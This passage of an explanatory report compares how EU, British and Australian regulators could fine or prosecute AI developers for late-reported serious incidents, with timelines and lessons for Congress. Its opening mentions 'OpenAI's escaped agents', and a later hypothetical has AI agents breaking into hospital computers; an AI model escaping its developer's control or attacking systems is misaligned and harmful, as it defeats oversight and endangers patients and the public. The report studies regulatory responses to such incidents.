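Asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

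No fine under these rules, or formal case that could lead to one, appears to be public as of early December 2026. Four months is too short a period to conclude much from this. The Commission opened its first case against the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

### The late-report case in Brussels

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report on day 33 would be 28 days late if the developer knew of the breach on day 0, and eight days late if it learned of it on day 20. The code is not law, so the Commission would still have to show that the delay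 was undue and at least negligent.

The Commission asks for the messages and incident logs on day 40. If the developer withholds the logs, the Commission can fine it without going to court, because the refusal is a separate ground for a fine. In this example, the logs arrive on day 90 and the case takes another 60 days to prepare, as in the American examples.

| Step | Day |
|---|---|
| The Commission opens the case and sends its preliminary findings | 150 |
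| The developer replies after the minimum 21 days | 171 |
| Officials finish assessing the reply and drafting the fine | 201 |
| Other departments finish commenting (ten working days) | 215 |
| The commissioners adopt the fine in writing (five working days) | 222 |

An American regulator that controlled its own lawsuits would file its complaint on day 220, so the Commission would impose its fine at about the time the American case began. The comparison makes the Commission look too fast, because the table uses the shortest ordinary periods and assumes that nobody delays the preliminary findings. A real Commission case could easily take years.

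The date of discovery matters less than it does under a penalty of $1 million a day. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million whichever date is used, though the length of the delay affects how much the Commission imposes. If the Commission set the date at day 0 and fined the developer €30 million, the developer could argue in court for day 20. It might win a reduction, but the judges could also raise the fine, which should discourage weak challenges.

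The European route works less well in an emergency. If AI agents were breaking into hospital computers, the Commission could order interim measures before opening a fine case, and could keep the model off the market. It would need preliminary evidence of a breach of the Act, as well as a risk of serious damage. Even a fast-track consultation between departments normally takes 48 hours. Officials can shorten that period, but issuing an order the same night would require several exceptions at once. The developer might also argue that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures, because Article 101 requires it to write procedures for fine cases and does not mention such measures.

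### British regulators and the Attorney General

The United Kingdom had no frontier AI statute in the autumn of 2026. If Parliament passes one, it can choose among several enforcement arrangements that British regulators already use.

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies without going to court. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. Ofcom must ask a court to have a website blocked. An AI regulator built this way could fine a developer for a late report on its own authority but would need a court order to cut off access to a model.

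The Health and Safety Executive, which polices workplaces, prosecutes employers in its own name in England and Wales. Courts set the fines, but its inspectors can order dangerous work to stop immediately. An employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the work stays stopped during the appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise. This power would suit the hospital case well. The Financial Conduct Authority can fine firms itself or prosecute them. In 2021 it prosecuted NatWest for failing to prevent money laundering, and a judge fined the bank about £265 million. In Scotland these regulators must leave criminal cases to the public prosecutor, so an AI regulator's control over prosecutions could depend on where the offence took place.

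The Attorney General, a government minister, superintends the main public prosecutors, which in practice means setting general expectations and answering for them in Parliament. Under a 2009 protocol, prosecutors make the decisions in individual cases, except for offences that need the Attorney General's consent and directions to protect national security. Even before the protocol, the head of the Serious Fraud Office made the final decision himself in the BAE Systems case, after hearing ministers' warnings. The Attorney General can also stop any Crown Court trial, including those brought by regulators.

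Consent rules give central government more control, because a minister can block a case by not responding. Most prosecutions under the Official Secrets Act 1989 need the Attorney General's consent. Bribery prosecutions, which often involve exports and foreign governments, used to need it too. The Bribery Act 2010 removed that ministerial veto and gave the decision to the heads of the prosecuting bodies, who must make it personally.

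An AI law could combine these approaches. The regulator could fine the developer for a late report without anyone's permission, but prosecuting a manager who deleted logs would require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the main prosecution service. If the Attorney General's consent were required instead, a minister who wanted the developer to build a data centre in Britain could quietly protect the manager.

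### Australia's Legal Services Directions

Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), must sue in the Federal Court to obtain a civil penalty. The ACCC's commissioners decide whether to sue, and the responsible minister may not direct them on competition cases. A judge then decides whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum penalty for a company to the greater of A$50 million and three times its gain from the breach. If the court cannot calculate the gain, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30 percent of the company's turnover during the breach.

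Australian regulators refer serious crimes to the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), for example, investigates cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, but the Director decides whether to prosecute. This means that lawyers who did not run the investigation review the case when a defendant could go to prison. It can also leave the regulator without any penalty if the prosecution fails, and a civil penalty case over the same conduct generally has to wait until the prosecution ends. In 2018 the Director charged several banks and bankers over a sale of shares, and by February 2022 had dropped every charge.

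Australia uses the Legal Services Directions, binding rules that the Attorney-General issues to government agencies, to keep government litigation consistent. Before an agency starts a lawsuit, it needs written legal advice that it has reasonable grounds. It must behave as a "model litigant", which includes dealing with cases promptly and appealing only if it has good prospects or a public interest reason. Constitutional and national security questions go to government lawyers. The agency must also report significant legal issues to the Attorney-General's Department, and before taking advice on a statute that another agency administers, it must consult that agency.

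In the late-report case, an Australian AI regulator would probably have to report its reading of "discovered" as a significant issue. The department could point out that an early discovery date would hurt the government in tax or fraud cases. The regulator could then narrow its argument or explain why incident reports are different, and it could file the suit either way. The government would get the warning that central control is supposed to provide, and nobody could stop the case by leaving a letter unanswered.

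Central government retains a veto, because the Attorney-General can issue a direction about a particular case. This takes a formal step, and most agency lawsuits go ahead without one. Only the Attorney-General can enforce the Directions, so a developer could not get a case dismissed by arguing that the regulator's legal advice was inadequate.

This weak enforcement has drawn criticism. In 2014 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended letting people complain to an ombudsman when an agency broke the model litigant rules. In 2023 a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a welfare scheme that had demanded unlawful repayments from hundreds of thousands of people. It criticised how departments had handled legal advice that cast doubt on the scheme, and recommended a review of the Directions. Rules that rely on agencies to report their own problems work badly when an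 agency does not want to find them. Neither inquiry measured whether the Directions make agencies' lawsuits more consistent, the benefit most relevant here.

Australia's experience also shows that a regulator that is free to sue might not do so. Another royal commission found in 2018 that the corporate regulator, which can bring its own civil cases, had seldom taken large banks to court and preferred to negotiate.

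### What an American legislature could borrow

| Arrangement | Who decides to act | Who sets the penalty | How central government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine | The commissioners | The commissioners, subject to the Court | By withholding a majority |
| British regulator's fine | The regulator | The regulator, subject to a tribunal | No routine veto |
| British offence needing consent | The prosecutor, with consent | A judge | By refusing consent or not answering, if a minister must give it |
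| Australian civil penalty | The regulator | A judge | By a direction about the case |
| Australian serious crime | The Director of Public Prosecutions | A judge | By a formal direction to the Director |

Copying the European fine would be risky for Congress because, under *Jarkesy*, the developer might be entitled to a jury trial. An American equivalent would also lack the commissioners' independence, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss all its members.

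Congress could copy several European procedures that raise neither problem. It could require the AI regulator to answer a warning from independent scientists within two weeks, and to adopt a written decision whenever it closes a case. It could also copy the rules on access to models and secret files. None of these procedures would let the regulator punish anyone without going to court.

The British practice of leaving individual cases to prosecutors depends heavily on ministers' restraint, which a statute cannot guarantee. An American law that required the Attorney General's consent for every AI prosecution would copy the power to block cases without the restraint that limits its use in Britain.

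Australia's civil system fits the American setting best because a court already sets the penalty, although an American defendant could ask for a jury. Congress could let the regulator sue and have the Justice Department publish standards for the regulator's lawsuits. The regulator would need written advice on the evidence and would have to tell the department about any new reading of a statute. The law should also say that a developer cannot use the regulator's breach of the standards as a defence. A president could still give the department an effective veto by ordering the regulator's head to follow its advice, and under Executive Order 14215 the Attorney General's legal opinions already bind the regulator's lawyers. If neither the president nor the Attorney General intervened, the regulator in the late-report case could notify the department on day 150, consider its objections while the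 developer prepared a reply, and still file on day 220.
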